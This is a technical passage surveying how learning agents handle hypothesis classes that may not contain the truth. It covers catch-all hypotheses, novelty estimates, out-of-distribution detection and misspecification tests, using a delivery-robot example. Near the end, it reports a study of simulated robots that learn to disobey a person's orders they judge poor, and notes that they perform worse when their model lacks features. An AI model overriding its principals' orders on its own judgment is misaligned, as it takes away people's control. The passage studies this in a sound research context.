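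Researchers disagree about whether this settles the problem. Wyeth and colleagues call their solution formal and general, while Kosoy and Pathak write that finding a "general and natural" class is still an open problem despite the progress with reflective oracles. They seem to disagree about what counts as natural, since Kosoy and Pathak don't claim the proofs are wrong.

### An agent smaller than its world

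Demski and Garrabrant raise an objection that applies even without other players. A robot is part of its building, so it has less memory and computing power than the building as a whole. It can't hold a detailed and accurate model of everything around it, let alone a class of such models to compare. AIXI avoids this problem only because it is defined as being outside its environment and far more powerful than anything in it.

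One reply relies on the log-loss guarantee, which holds even if no hypothesis in the class is true. For a universal class, it bounds log loss relative to any computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant accept this but note that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions still assume realizability.

Another reply is that a true model may be small even if the world is large. The laws of physics and a description of the starting conditions might fit in the robot's memory. But running the model far enough to predict tomorrow's deliveries could take more computation than the robot has. If the robot can't compute the probability of the latest observation under a model, it can't update that model's weight.

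The robot could try to assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished, but this raises the realizability problem again, in mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A prior over mathematical facts therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth as it proves more theorems.

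Defenders of the idealized agents can also say that nobody intends to run them, and that an abstract model can still explain how practical systems work. Demski and Garrabrant agree in general, but think this idealization removes part of the problem because it places the agent outside its world, where it doesn't have to deal with self-reference or limited computation. Reflective oracles help with self-reference, but the agents that use them still need unlimited processing power.

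*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses another part of the objection. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. With reflective oracles, the class can contain all computable universes and still have a grain of truth.

This changes what the agents learn from their own choices. When two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to nearly best replies given their beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to each other. Each agent's hypotheses now include the agent itself, but the agent is still too large to physically build.

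### A mentor who reacts to the agent

A deferring agent always has at least one other learner nearby, its mentor. The following points are inferences from Cohen and Hutter's definitions, not published results.

Realizability can hold even if the mentor reacts to the agent. Mentor-models can depend on the whole history, so the class can include a model of a person who becomes careless after a thousand safe deliveries. If a program could simulate that person's choices, a universal class of mentor-models contains a correct one.

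The difficulty arises for robots with limited computing power, which includes any we could build. Suppose the mentor runs a copy of the robot's software to see which of two routes it expects her to take, and then takes the other one. To predict her, the robot would need the result of its own calculation before the calculation had finished. Her method needs slightly more computation than the robot's, so a robot whose models must all run within its own computing limit has no correct model of her. A more powerful robot would have the same problem, because she could run a copy of that one too. If both had access to a reflective oracle, the robot could assign a probability of one half to each route, as in the paradox above.

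If the mentor only chooses actions when the robot defers, a wrong mentor-model undermines the performance results but not the safety theorem, which depends only on the world-model being right. In practice, a mentor may also walk around the depot, move parcels and enter the rewards. This makes her part of the environment, so the true world-model has to describe her too.

Enlarging the hypothesis class cannot solve the problem that arises when the mentor knows more than the robot. Suppose the yard floods on 30% of days. The mentor has a camera and drives through only when the yard is dry, but the robot cannot tell whether it is flooded. After the robot has deferred to the mentor many times, every trip through the yard has been dry, so the robot's posterior favors models in which the yard almost never floods. When the robot starts choosing this route itself, it meets a flood on 30% of its trips.

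Cohen and Hutter's world-models don't take into account who chose an action. The correct probability of a dry yard is 100% when the mentor chose to enter and 70% when the robot did, so no world-model can be right in both cases. The designers could fix this by giving the robot the camera, or by treating "the mentor drives through the yard" and "the robot drives through the yard" as different actions. Adding more world-models wouldn't help unless the designers also changed what the models take as input.

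If the depot has several robots, reflective oracles could restore part of the 2020 safety guarantee. Leike and colleagues' hypothesis class meets the closure condition in Cohen and Hutter's proof for every event that a program can recognize. A pessimistic robot with this class would therefore have the guarantee for those events when the other robots are Bayes-optimal and use the same oracle.

It is less clear that the other robots could also be pessimistic. Corollary 24 covers agents that maximize average reward, but a pessimistic agent uses a set of models with a sharp cutoff at β. A tiny change in the weights can add a whole model to that set or remove one, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Kosoy and Pathak respond to environments like these by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

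## Can an agent reserve probability for hypotheses it has not thought of?

If no practical hypothesis class is sure to contain the truth, designers could set aside some probability for whatever the class leaves out. For example, an agent might give 98% of its prior to the world-models it has and 2% to "something else". But to use that 2%, the agent needs to know what "something else" predicts and how good or bad each action would be if "something else" were true.

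### The catch-all hypothesis

The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the stated hypotheses is true. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, takes the name from the philosopher Abner Shimony, who wanted a theory of open-minded scientific reasoning. In *Vindication*, Shimony describes his central principle, the "tempering condition", which requires that every seriously proposed hypothesis get a high enough prior to have a chance of acceptance. An ordinary Bayesian agent can't do this for a hypothesis proposed late, because the hypothesis already has zero weight and stays at zero.

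Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. Physicists could not be sure that either theory was true, so a complete list of hypotheses needed a third, catch-all entry, "neither". Bayes' rule then requires the probability of each observation if neither theory is true. Salmon calls this probability totally intractable. The catch-all includes every theory that nobody has thought of yet, so estimating the probability would mean guessing the future history of science.

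In a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Leonard Savage suggested completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". George Barnard asked how likely a penny would be to land heads if "something else" were true. Savage conceded that such probabilities are vague, but thought the method would work as long as "something else" was itself improbable.

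An example in Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016) shows why a small prior may not be enough. A food inspector thinks a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20% chance in an unclean one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and one in 3,125 if it is unclean. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, "unclean" is now more than three million times as probable as "clean".

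Suppose she had also given 1% of her prior to a catch-all. The posterior probability of "unclean" is then almost 100% if five positive tests are impossible under the catch-all, but only 1.6% if they are certain. The catch-all began with little weight, but the data were so improbable under both named hypotheses that the answer now depends almost entirely on how probable the data are under the catch-all, which she doesn't know.

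Salmon avoids the problem by comparing only named theories with each other. The unknown number changes both posteriors by the same factor, so it cancels in their ratio. "Unclean" is still three million times as probable as "clean", whatever the catch-all predicts.

Ratios aren't enough for a pessimistic agent, because its pessimistic set must hold more than β of the total weight. In the 1962 discussion, Dennis Lindley held that every posterior is conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far. A pessimistic agent could follow him and apply β to the weight of its known models alone, but it would then act exactly as if it had no catch-all. Barnard objected that such probabilities can't be compared if they come from different lists of hypotheses. Likewise, a β of 0.95 means something different for an agent whose list leaves out more.

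### Giving the unknown a likelihood

Designers could answer Barnard's question with a number. The robot from the earlier example has three models of its motor, with failure chances of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Designers could add a catch-all hypothesis that has a prior of 2% and gives every run a failure chance of one half. After 500 safe runs, the catch-all's posterior weight would be below 10⁻¹⁵¹.

The depot then fits the new motor, which fails in half of all runs. The catch-all happens to assign exactly this failure probability, but it predicted the old motor so badly that it takes about 580 runs with the new motor to overtake the 0.1 model. A catch-all with a fixed likelihood is updated like any other hypothesis, so a long uneventful period removes almost all of its probability before the robot needs it.

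The designers could instead stop its weight from ever falling below 2%. A single failure would then raise it to about 90%, and about nine successful runs would bring it back down. The robot would respond quickly to surprises, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the old motor failed. It would still have no warning before the new motor's first run.

Astronomers have tried more careful ways of reserving probability for the unforeseen. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two methods for combining measurements that may be wrong in ways nobody anticipated. One gives each measurement some probability of being worthless, in which case it has no influence on the result. The other allows for an unknown shift in each measurement and an unknown error in its stated precision.

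In three case studies, both methods increased the central uncertainty, usually by a factor of about two, and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. Their results usually differed by only about a factor of ten. Hatfield cautions that both methods are models, and that real unknown errors may not follow either of them. Both also estimate hidden errors by comparing independent measurements, but a robot that has never used a new motor has no measurements of it to compare.

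### Adding a hypothesis when someone thinks of it

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, the catch-all is the set of all probability distributions that no named hypothesis covers. They leave its prior and likelihood unspecified and focus on what happens when a new hypothesis arrives.

Five positive tests out of five would be surprising even in an unclean kitchen, so the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

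1. She takes a prior for the new hypothesis out of the catch-all's share, which leaves a smaller catch-all.
2. She keeps the ratios between the priors of the old hypotheses as they were.
3. She applies Bayes' rule to the old evidence again, with the new hypothesis included.

If all three named hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen. Between such revisions, the inspector uses only probabilities conditional on her named hypotheses, so she doesn't have to include the unknown quantities in every calculation.

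This procedure doesn't determine the new hypothesis's prior, which the inspector must choose on other grounds. It also doesn't specify when she should look for a new hypothesis or where she might find one. Wenmackers and Romeijn mostly consider new theories about a fixed set of possible observations, so a new theory about motors wouldn't help a robot whose sensors can't tell the motors apart.

Adding new hypotheses can also do harm. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, find that once someone has added the true hypothesis to the agent's list, the agent's forecasts are sure to approach the truth if the number of later additions has a finite limit. If false hypotheses can keep arriving forever, the forecasts may never settle.

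Suppose an agent has the fair-coin hypothesis and has seen 20 flips of a fair coin. Someone then proposes a hypothesis made to fit all 20 results. It assigns them a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis assigns them about one in a million. If the new hypothesis gets a prior of only 0.001, it still ends up with about 99.9% of the posterior, and its next forecast may be badly wrong. Later flips will count against it, but by then someone may have proposed another hypothesis that fits the longer record. Limiting the total prior available for new hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because fitting a longer record makes up for a smaller prior.

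Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair combines such a limit with a rule about old evidence. The agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so the hypothesis gains nothing from fitting old data. The agent's forecasts of the next observation then approach the truth with probability 1 once the true hypothesis is on the list. But under this rule, the inspector's five positive tests would no longer support the hypothesis that her strips are contaminated, and she would have to run more tests.

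Economists have a similar rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for people who become aware of new possibilities. It keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the old possibilities, just as ordinary Bayesian updating keeps the ratios among those that remain when some are ruled out. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule from assumptions about choices, including that new options don't change how a person ranks lotteries. Suppose a buyer gives a 60% chance to a share price of $100 and 40% to a price of $120. She then learns that lawsuits are possible and gives them 10%. The other two probabilities fall to 54% and 36%, so their ratio is still three to two.

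Nothing in the rule justifies giving lawsuits 10% rather than 1% or 50%. Keeping the old ratio may also be wrong. If the $120 price depended on an invention that a lawsuit could block, learning about lawsuits should make that price less likely relative to the other price. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the approach so that a discovery can also rule out states that once seemed possible.

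Both methods help the robot if its mentor realizes, before the robot uses a new motor, that the motor might be bad. The mentor could add a model in which the motor fails half the time, and the robot could then plan with that model. If nobody thinks of this in time, neither method makes the robot more careful the first time it uses the motor.

### Estimating the chance of something new

It is sometimes possible to estimate how likely something new is without describing it. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once:

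Chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen once) / (number of observations)

Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 situations and sorted them into kinds, such as "blocked corridor" or "wet floor", and 20 of those kinds occurred exactly once. The estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%.

This works because a situation picked at random from the 1,000 has exactly a 2% chance of being one of the 20 whose kind doesn't appear among the other 999. If the order of the situations carries no information, the latest one is like a random pick, so the chance that its kind was new when it arrived was also about 2%. The chance for the next situation should be almost the same. The estimate is only approximate, because the number of kinds seen once could easily have been 15 or 25 by luck.

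The assumption about order is called exchangeability: any reordering of the same observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it. The philosopher and statistician Sandy Zabell discussed exchangeable processes that handle unseen kinds in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992). One simple process works like an urn with a black ball of weight θ and a colored ball of weight 1 for each past observation. Drawing a colored ball means that its kind occurs again, and drawing the black ball means that a new kind appears. After n observations:

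Chance of a new kind = θ / (n + θ)

With θ = 20 and n = 1,000, the chance is also about 2%. The designers can use the formula without listing the missing kinds, but they have to choose θ or estimate it from data. The chance falls as n grows, at a rate that depends on the process.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a robot, and it can fail in several ways:

- **The world may change.** On the morning when the depot fits new motors, the next situation is certain to be new, but the estimate is still 2%.
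- **An adversary may choose the situations.** Someone who shows the robot only common situations can bring the number of kinds seen once down to zero. The robot then estimates no chance of anything new just before the adversary presents it.
- **The robot's own choices affect what it meets.** If a careful mentor led the first 1,000 trips along the corridor, their record says little about the yard.

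The estimate also depends on how the designers sort situations. It is 100% if they record every detail, because all 1,000 situations are then different, and zero if they put every situation into a single kind called "delivery".

Even a good estimate is the wrong weight for the catch-all, because the 2% includes in-class novelty, such as a first flood that the robot's models already describe. It also leaves out familiar-looking situations that no model describes correctly, such as the slowly weakening corridor floor.

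### What value should the unknown have?

Suppose the designers permanently fix the catch-all's weight at 2% anyway. They still have to decide how much each action is worth if the catch-all is true. The calculations below are original illustrations based on Cohen and Hutter's definitions, not published results.

The cautious choice is for the catch-all to assign a value of zero to every action. After 500 safe runs with the old motor, the 0.001 model has about 97% of the weight, the catch-all 2% and the 0.01 model 1%. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic set contains only the 0.001 model, so the robot uses the new motor as before. At β = 0.98, the set also contains the catch-all. Every plan, including using the courier, then has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot defers at every step. More safe runs don't help, because the catch-all's weight never falls.

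A catch-all that is left out of the set changes the agent's behavior only slightly. The known models share 98% of the weight, so an agent with β = 0.95 acts like an agent with no catch-all and β = 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. It is a little more pessimistic about dangers its models already cover, but no more careful about other dangers.

A different constant doesn't solve the problem. If the catch-all gives every action a value of 0.5, the new motor and the courier both have a worst case of 0.5, so the robot can't choose between them. An agent that averages over its hypotheses would add the same amount to every plan's value, so the plans' ranking wouldn't change. But Ebtekar and Cohen's agent would still compare the total with its deferral threshold. With L = 99, a 2% chance of −99 at every step lowers even a perfect plan to −1, so the agent would always defer to a mentor.

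The catch-all is useful for choosing only if it gives different actions different values. One possibility is to make its value depend on how familiar an action is. Suppose the robot can take its usual route, the yard or a roof ramp that it has never tried. The designers use a separate urn with θ = 20 for each route, and count a trip that meets a new kind of situation as worth zero:

| Route | Trips so far | Value in the known models | Chance of a new kind | Value in the catch-all |
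|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 975 | 0.60 | 2% | 0.59 |
| Yard | 25 | 0.90 | 44% | 0.50 |
| Roof ramp | 0 | 0.95 | 100% | 0 |

With the catch-all in its pessimistic set, the robot takes the usual route, even though that route has the lowest value under the known models. If the ramp is the only way out, the best worst-case value is zero, so the mentor takes over. If the mentor makes 13 more trips through the yard without changing the known models' estimates, the yard's value under the catch-all rises just above that of the usual route, and the robot starts using the yard. This agent defers when all its options are unfamiliar, and it can learn to stop deferring.

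The Good–Turing estimate would work less well here because it is unreliable for small samples. If the agent had made two trips up the ramp and met the same kind of situation both times, no kind would have occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of meeting a new kind would be zero, while the urn formula would still give 91%.

The designers also had to choose a value for a new kind of situation, and they chose zero. Karni and Vierø (2014) study a related problem for people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. Their model includes a belief about how likely such a discovery is and a utility for the unimaginable consequences, which may not exist. In principle, an observer could infer both from a person's choices. A robot has no earlier preferences to infer them from, so its designers must choose the utility themselves. Zero may be far too low for a depot where most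 surprises are harmless.

Making value depend on familiarity also assumes that the unknown is mostly harmless on familiar routes. But "something else" includes the hypothesis that the usual corridor collapses tomorrow as much as the hypothesis that the ramp does. The new catch-all is therefore narrower than the hypothesis that every stated model is false. It is closer to the disaster twins described earlier, although the twins have definite likelihoods, so Bayes' rule can update them. Ebtekar and Cohen's design uses stopping complexity instead of a hand-made list of kinds.

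With a hand-made list, the robot's caution depends on what the designers chose to count. If they count trips by route and ignore the motor, the first run with the new motor along the usual corridor is counted as trip 976. The robot still estimates its chance of meeting something new at about 2%, so it drives off without consulting its mentor.

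## Can an agent tell that a situation lies outside its hypotheses?

An agent can often discover that all its hypotheses are wrong, but usually only after spending some time in the new situation. To notice this earlier, it has to judge by how the situation looks. Methods for doing so often work, but they all depend on assumptions about how unfamiliar things differ from familiar ones.

### Models can agree and all be wrong

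Some cautious agents, such as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, ask for help when their models disagree. Disagreement shows that the agent doesn't yet know which of its models is right, but it isn't evidence about whether any of them is right.

Suppose the delivery robot has only two models of its new motor, with failure chances of 0.01 and 0.1 and equal weights. The motor really fails in half of all runs. With the same rewards as before, a run looks better than the courier in both models. If exactly half of the runs then fail, the posterior changes as follows:

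| Runs | Failures | Weight of the 0.1 model | Chance of at least that many failures if the 0.1 model is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.998% | 0.16% |
| 20 | 10 | over 99.9999999% | 0.0007% |

The robot becomes almost certain of the 0.1 model even as that model becomes hard to believe, because Bayes' rule rescales the weights after every step and so discards information about how badly the class as a whole predicted.

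### Testing the whole class

An agent can keep that information by recording the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of everything it has observed, averaged over the hypotheses in its class by prior weight. The agent has to compare this value with something to tell whether it is suspiciously low, since even under a correct model of a fair coin, any particular sequence of 20 flips has a probability of about one in a million.

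The agent can compare how fast the marginal likelihood falls with how fast the models predict it will fall. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. If the 0.1 model were true, its average surprise would be 0.47 bits per run, but with the new motor it is 1.74 bits. When the marginal likelihood falls this much faster than every model predicts, the whole class is probably wrong.

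A predictive check makes a similar comparison for one feature of the data:

1. The designers choose a feature, such as the number of failures in the last 20 runs.
2. The agent simulates many sets of 20 runs, each time picking a model at random according to its posterior weight.
3. It counts how often the simulated number is at least as extreme as the real one.
4. If this almost never happens, it raises an alarm.

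Whether a model passes a check depends on which feature of the data is checked. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, and the agent's only model is a fair coin. In 100 flips there are exactly 50 heads, so the model passes a check on the number of heads. It fails a check on the number of switches between heads and tails, because a fair coin would switch all 99 times with a probability of only about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹.

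An agent that repeats a predictive check after every step will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, even if one of its models is true. A sequential test avoids this. The designers choose a rival forecast, such as "half of all runs fail", and the agent keeps track of this ratio:

(probability the rival gave to the data) / (highest probability any model in the class gave to the data)

If some model in the class is true, the ratio is at most the rival's probability divided by the true model's. That bound is a martingale that starts at 1, so by the inequality used in the 2020 safety proof, it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. An agent that raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm.

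Each failure multiplies the ratio against the 0.1 model by 5, and each safe run multiplies it by about 0.56. If failures and safe runs alternate, the ratio passes 1,000 within 14 runs.

This assumes that the test begins with the new motor. If the test had started 500 safe runs earlier, with the old motor, the rival would need hundreds more runs to recover, like the catch-all with a fixed failure chance. To avoid this delay, the agent can start a new copy of the test at every run and add up the copies' ratios, weighting the copy that starts at run k by 1/(k(k + 1)). These weights add up to one, so the false-alarm limit stays the same. The alarm then takes up to 38 runs with the new motor.

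Enlarging the hypothesis class makes it harder to reject. If the rival is in the class, the ratio can never exceed 1. A class of all computable world-models contains every computable rival, so no test of this kind can reject it.

All these checks also need data from the new situation. Fourteen runs with a bad motor earned the depot only about 2 units less reward than using the courier would have. But if a failure destroyed the robot, the depot would have a 50% chance of losing it on the first run, long before any alarm.

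### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs before acting

To avoid that first run, the robot has to notice from its sensors that the motor is unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier is poor at this because it assigns every input to one of the classes it learned in training. In 2013, Walter Scheirer and co-authors formalized open-set recognition, a task in which inputs may belong to classes absent from training and the classifier should reject those that do.

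They measured the danger of wrongly accepting such inputs by open-space risk. Open space is the part of the input space that is far from all the training examples of a known class. For that class, the risk is:

(size of the open space that the classifier accepts) / (size of all the space that it accepts)

Suppose the robot recognizes its old type of motor by weight. The training examples cover the range from 6 to 8 kg, other parts weigh less than 5 kg, and the heaviest possible object weighs 50 kg. The designers treat anything more than 1 kg outside the range of the examples as open space. Three rules all classify the training data perfectly:

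| Rule for "old motor" | Accepted range | Open space accepted | Open-space risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 kg | 45 kg | 41 kg | 0.91 |
| 5 to 12 kg | 7 kg | 3 kg | 0.43 |
| 5 to 9 kg | 4 kg | 0 kg | 0 |

Scheirer and co-authors trained classifiers to keep both open-space risk and training error low. A linear classifier normally accepts everything on one side of a boundary. They added a second, parallel boundary, so theirs accepted only the region between the two.

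The measure depends on which features the designers choose. A new motor that weighs 7 kg would pass all three rules, however unreliable it was.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a closely related task. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as training a classifier on known classes so that it can sort inputs from those classes correctly and flag inputs from any other class. A simple early method, from 2017, flagged an input if the classifier's highest class probability was low. But many classifiers become more confident as an input moves away from their decision boundary, so they might label a 40 kg object "old motor" with high confidence. Other methods measure how far an input is from the training examples.

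Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar situations and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then in 100,000 situations the robot will correctly call its mentor 95 times and call her unnecessarily 4,995 times.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector also compares inputs with training data, not with the agent's hypotheses. Like the Good–Turing estimate, it may therefore flag new inputs that the agent's hypotheses already cover and miss dangers that look familiar, such as the weakening corridor floor.

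### Unfamiliar images can have a high likelihood

A generative model learns a probability distribution over whole inputs, such as images. Flagging images to which the model gives a low likelihood can fail badly as a way to detect unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images.

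They concluded that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training data or inputs like it. For one restricted type of model, their analysis showed that the problem would persist whatever parameter values training produced. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images rather than what the images depicted.

An unusual input can have a high likelihood, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, 100 flips usually contain about 90 heads. But the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would therefore miss it. A predictive check on the number of heads would catch it, because all 100 flips land heads only about once in 38,000 attempts. A detector based on likelihood has to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as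 well as unusually low.

Researchers have since developed other scores. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compared several of them on the same pair of image collections using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

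One version of a method that compares likelihoods scored 0.947 at normal brightness but 0.312, worse than guessing, when the experimenters made the house numbers 1.8 times as bright. The steadiest method stayed between 0.944 and 0.993 at every brightness, and the paper's own method, ROSE, ranged from 0.807 to 0.965. These results are old and cover one pair of image collections, but they show that a small change in the unfamiliar images can make a good detector fail.

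The 2018 finding applies only to raw likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves pointed out that other measures and training methods could detect unfamiliar inputs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) observe that detectors work reasonably well in practice, although most theoretical results suggest they shouldn't.

### What makes detection possible in theory

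Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some method, trained only on familiar inputs, has an expected error that approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow. The error must approach this minimum at a common rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

Detection fails this test if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose 30% of the robot's photographs of old motors are completely dark, and so are 30% of its photographs of new motors. A detector that flags dark photographs is wrong about 30% of old motors, and one that accepts them is wrong about 30% of new motors. If one photograph in ten shows a new motor, flagging the dark ones gives a total error of 27% and accepting them gives 3%. If nine in ten show a new motor, the two figures swap. The training photographs show only old motors, so the detector can't learn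 from them which policy is better.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection may not be learnable even if the two kinds of input never overlap. For fully connected neural networks, a standard type, they show that the lack of overlap is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere, so different settings need different ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove a stronger negative result, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. A lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough for a detector to learn to tell them apart, even with no limit on the detector's complexity and even if some cases may require much more data than others. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs might lie in gaps of any size. A robot that has seen old motors of 6.0, 6.4 and 7.1 kg can't rule out that a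 new type weighs exactly 6.2 kg.

They then investigate which extra assumptions would make detection possible:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the data needed may vary by case | Learnable with one sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
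| A sufficiently smooth distribution of familiar or of unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without holes or dents | No, with two or more features | No |
| A convex region and a continuous distribution of familiar inputs | Yes | No |

Their general method checks an input against every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that could have produced the examples, and accepts the input only if none of them would make it unfamiliar. If old and new motors always differ by more than 0.5 kg, for instance, the robot can safely accept any weight within 0.5 kg of an example. The three examples above then let it accept weights from 5.5 to 7.6 kg. The robot would flag an old motor that weighed 8 kg, but it would never accept a new type. More examples would reduce the false alarms.

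This guarantee also depends on realizability, because the method starts with a set of possible combinations that must include the real one. If a manufacturer makes a new motor that differs from an old one by only 0.2 kg, the assumed minimum distance is false, and the robot may accept the new motor without warning. Using detection theory moves the assumption from the world-models to the detector. This may still be an improvement, because designers can probably judge a minimum difference in weight more easily than the complete behavior of a depot.

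### Realizability cannot be verified in general

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, proves that ordinary data can't always establish whether realizability holds. His result concerns agents that learn a value function, which predicts total future reward from a state and an action. Realizability here means that the agent's class of functions contains the value function of the best policy. For any sample size, there are some environments where no test for realizability is much more reliable than a coin toss.

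The proof can be translated into an example about parcels. Every parcel has one of a million codes, and the robot's class contains a single function, which predicts a success rate of one half for each code. There are two possible worlds:

- In the random world, every delivery has a 50% chance of success, so the function is correct.
- In the fixed world, a coin toss settled the outcome for each code long ago, so some codes always succeed and the rest always fail. The function is wrong by one half for every code.

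As long as no code repeats, the robot's data look like fair coin tosses in both worlds. With 100 deliveries, the chance that any code repeats is about 0.5%. If the two worlds are equally likely, even the best test is therefore right at most about 50.25% of the time. With more possible codes, this figure gets closer to 50%.

The robot could tell the worlds apart by delivering parcels with the same code several times. Jiang notes that an agent can probably return to exactly the same state only in a simulator. It certainly cannot do so after entering a trap.

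Jiang's theorem isn't about Bayesian priors, but the same difficulty arises for them in this example. An agent whose only world-model gives every delivery a 50% chance of success can't tell from these data whether its model is true. A sequential test can show that a class of models is wrong, but not that it is right.

Jiang responds by replacing realizability with weaker conditions about averages over the data, which a learner can estimate. In the fixed world, for example, the function is wrong about every code but right about the overall success rate. Checking his conditions in full would still take a lot of work, because they have to hold for every function in the class and for every distribution of situations that the resulting policies could produce.

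### Testing a model of what a person wants

Some researchers have built misspecification tests into robots that learn what a person wants. Each robot's hypotheses describe the person's preferences, and its evidence comes from the person's orders or corrections.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person's reward depends on several features of each action, and the robot estimates from past orders how much each feature matters. It then takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Most simulations had ten actions and ten features, and the person sometimes gave poor orders.

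With the right features, such a robot eventually performed better than one that always obeyed, because it learned to ignore the poor orders. With extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than with the right ones and still came to outperform the always-obedient robot. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and could perform worse than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

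The robot can also test for missing features. It obeys its first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the action the person ordered. If the features are right, the two actions should nearly always match, because some set of preferences makes almost any sensible order the best choice. If they differ too often, the robot goes on obeying every order. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

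Suppose the robot knows only about speed, but the person also cares about noise. If she orders a medium speed, the robot can't explain the order, because anyone who cared only about speed would choose the fastest or the slowest option. With ten speeds, the robot can explain only two of the ten possible orders.

The test is much weaker when the robot knows more features. With ten actions and nine known features, there are almost always some preferences that would make any given action the best one, because of the geometry of ten points in nine dimensions. A robot that lacked just one of the ten features would therefore nearly always pass, even if the missing feature was the most important. The test also relies on the robot estimating preferences by finding those that make the orders most probable. Milli and colleagues don't know of a similarly simple test for a robot that averages over a Bayesian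 posterior.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested a different method on a real robot arm with seven joints. The robot estimates a person's preferences together with a confidence level, which reflects how closely the person's behavior fits those preferences. If confidence is low for every set of preferences the robot considers, it can treat this as a sign that its hypotheses are missing something.

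In one experiment, 12 people guided the robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could account for the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. It had 19 combinations of preferences and nine confidence levels, from 0.01 to 100.

When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right preferences. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a preference the robot had no hypothesis for, confidence was low for all 19 combinations.

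Two other cases went less well. When the arm started from a different position, some demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot became confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. In the other case, the robot did have a hypothesis for what people were trying to do, which was to keep the cup close to the table. But they lowered it gradually, while the ideal path in the robot's model went straight down. A single demonstration didn't clearly identify the right preferences, although all 12 together did.

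When a person physically corrects the robot, it calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence is inversely proportional to the difference between the squared strengths of the real push and the gentlest push. Suppose the real push has a squared strength of 100. If the gentlest push has a squared strength of 90, the difference is 10. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the gentlest push has a squared strength of only 10, the difference is 90 and confidence is nine times lower.

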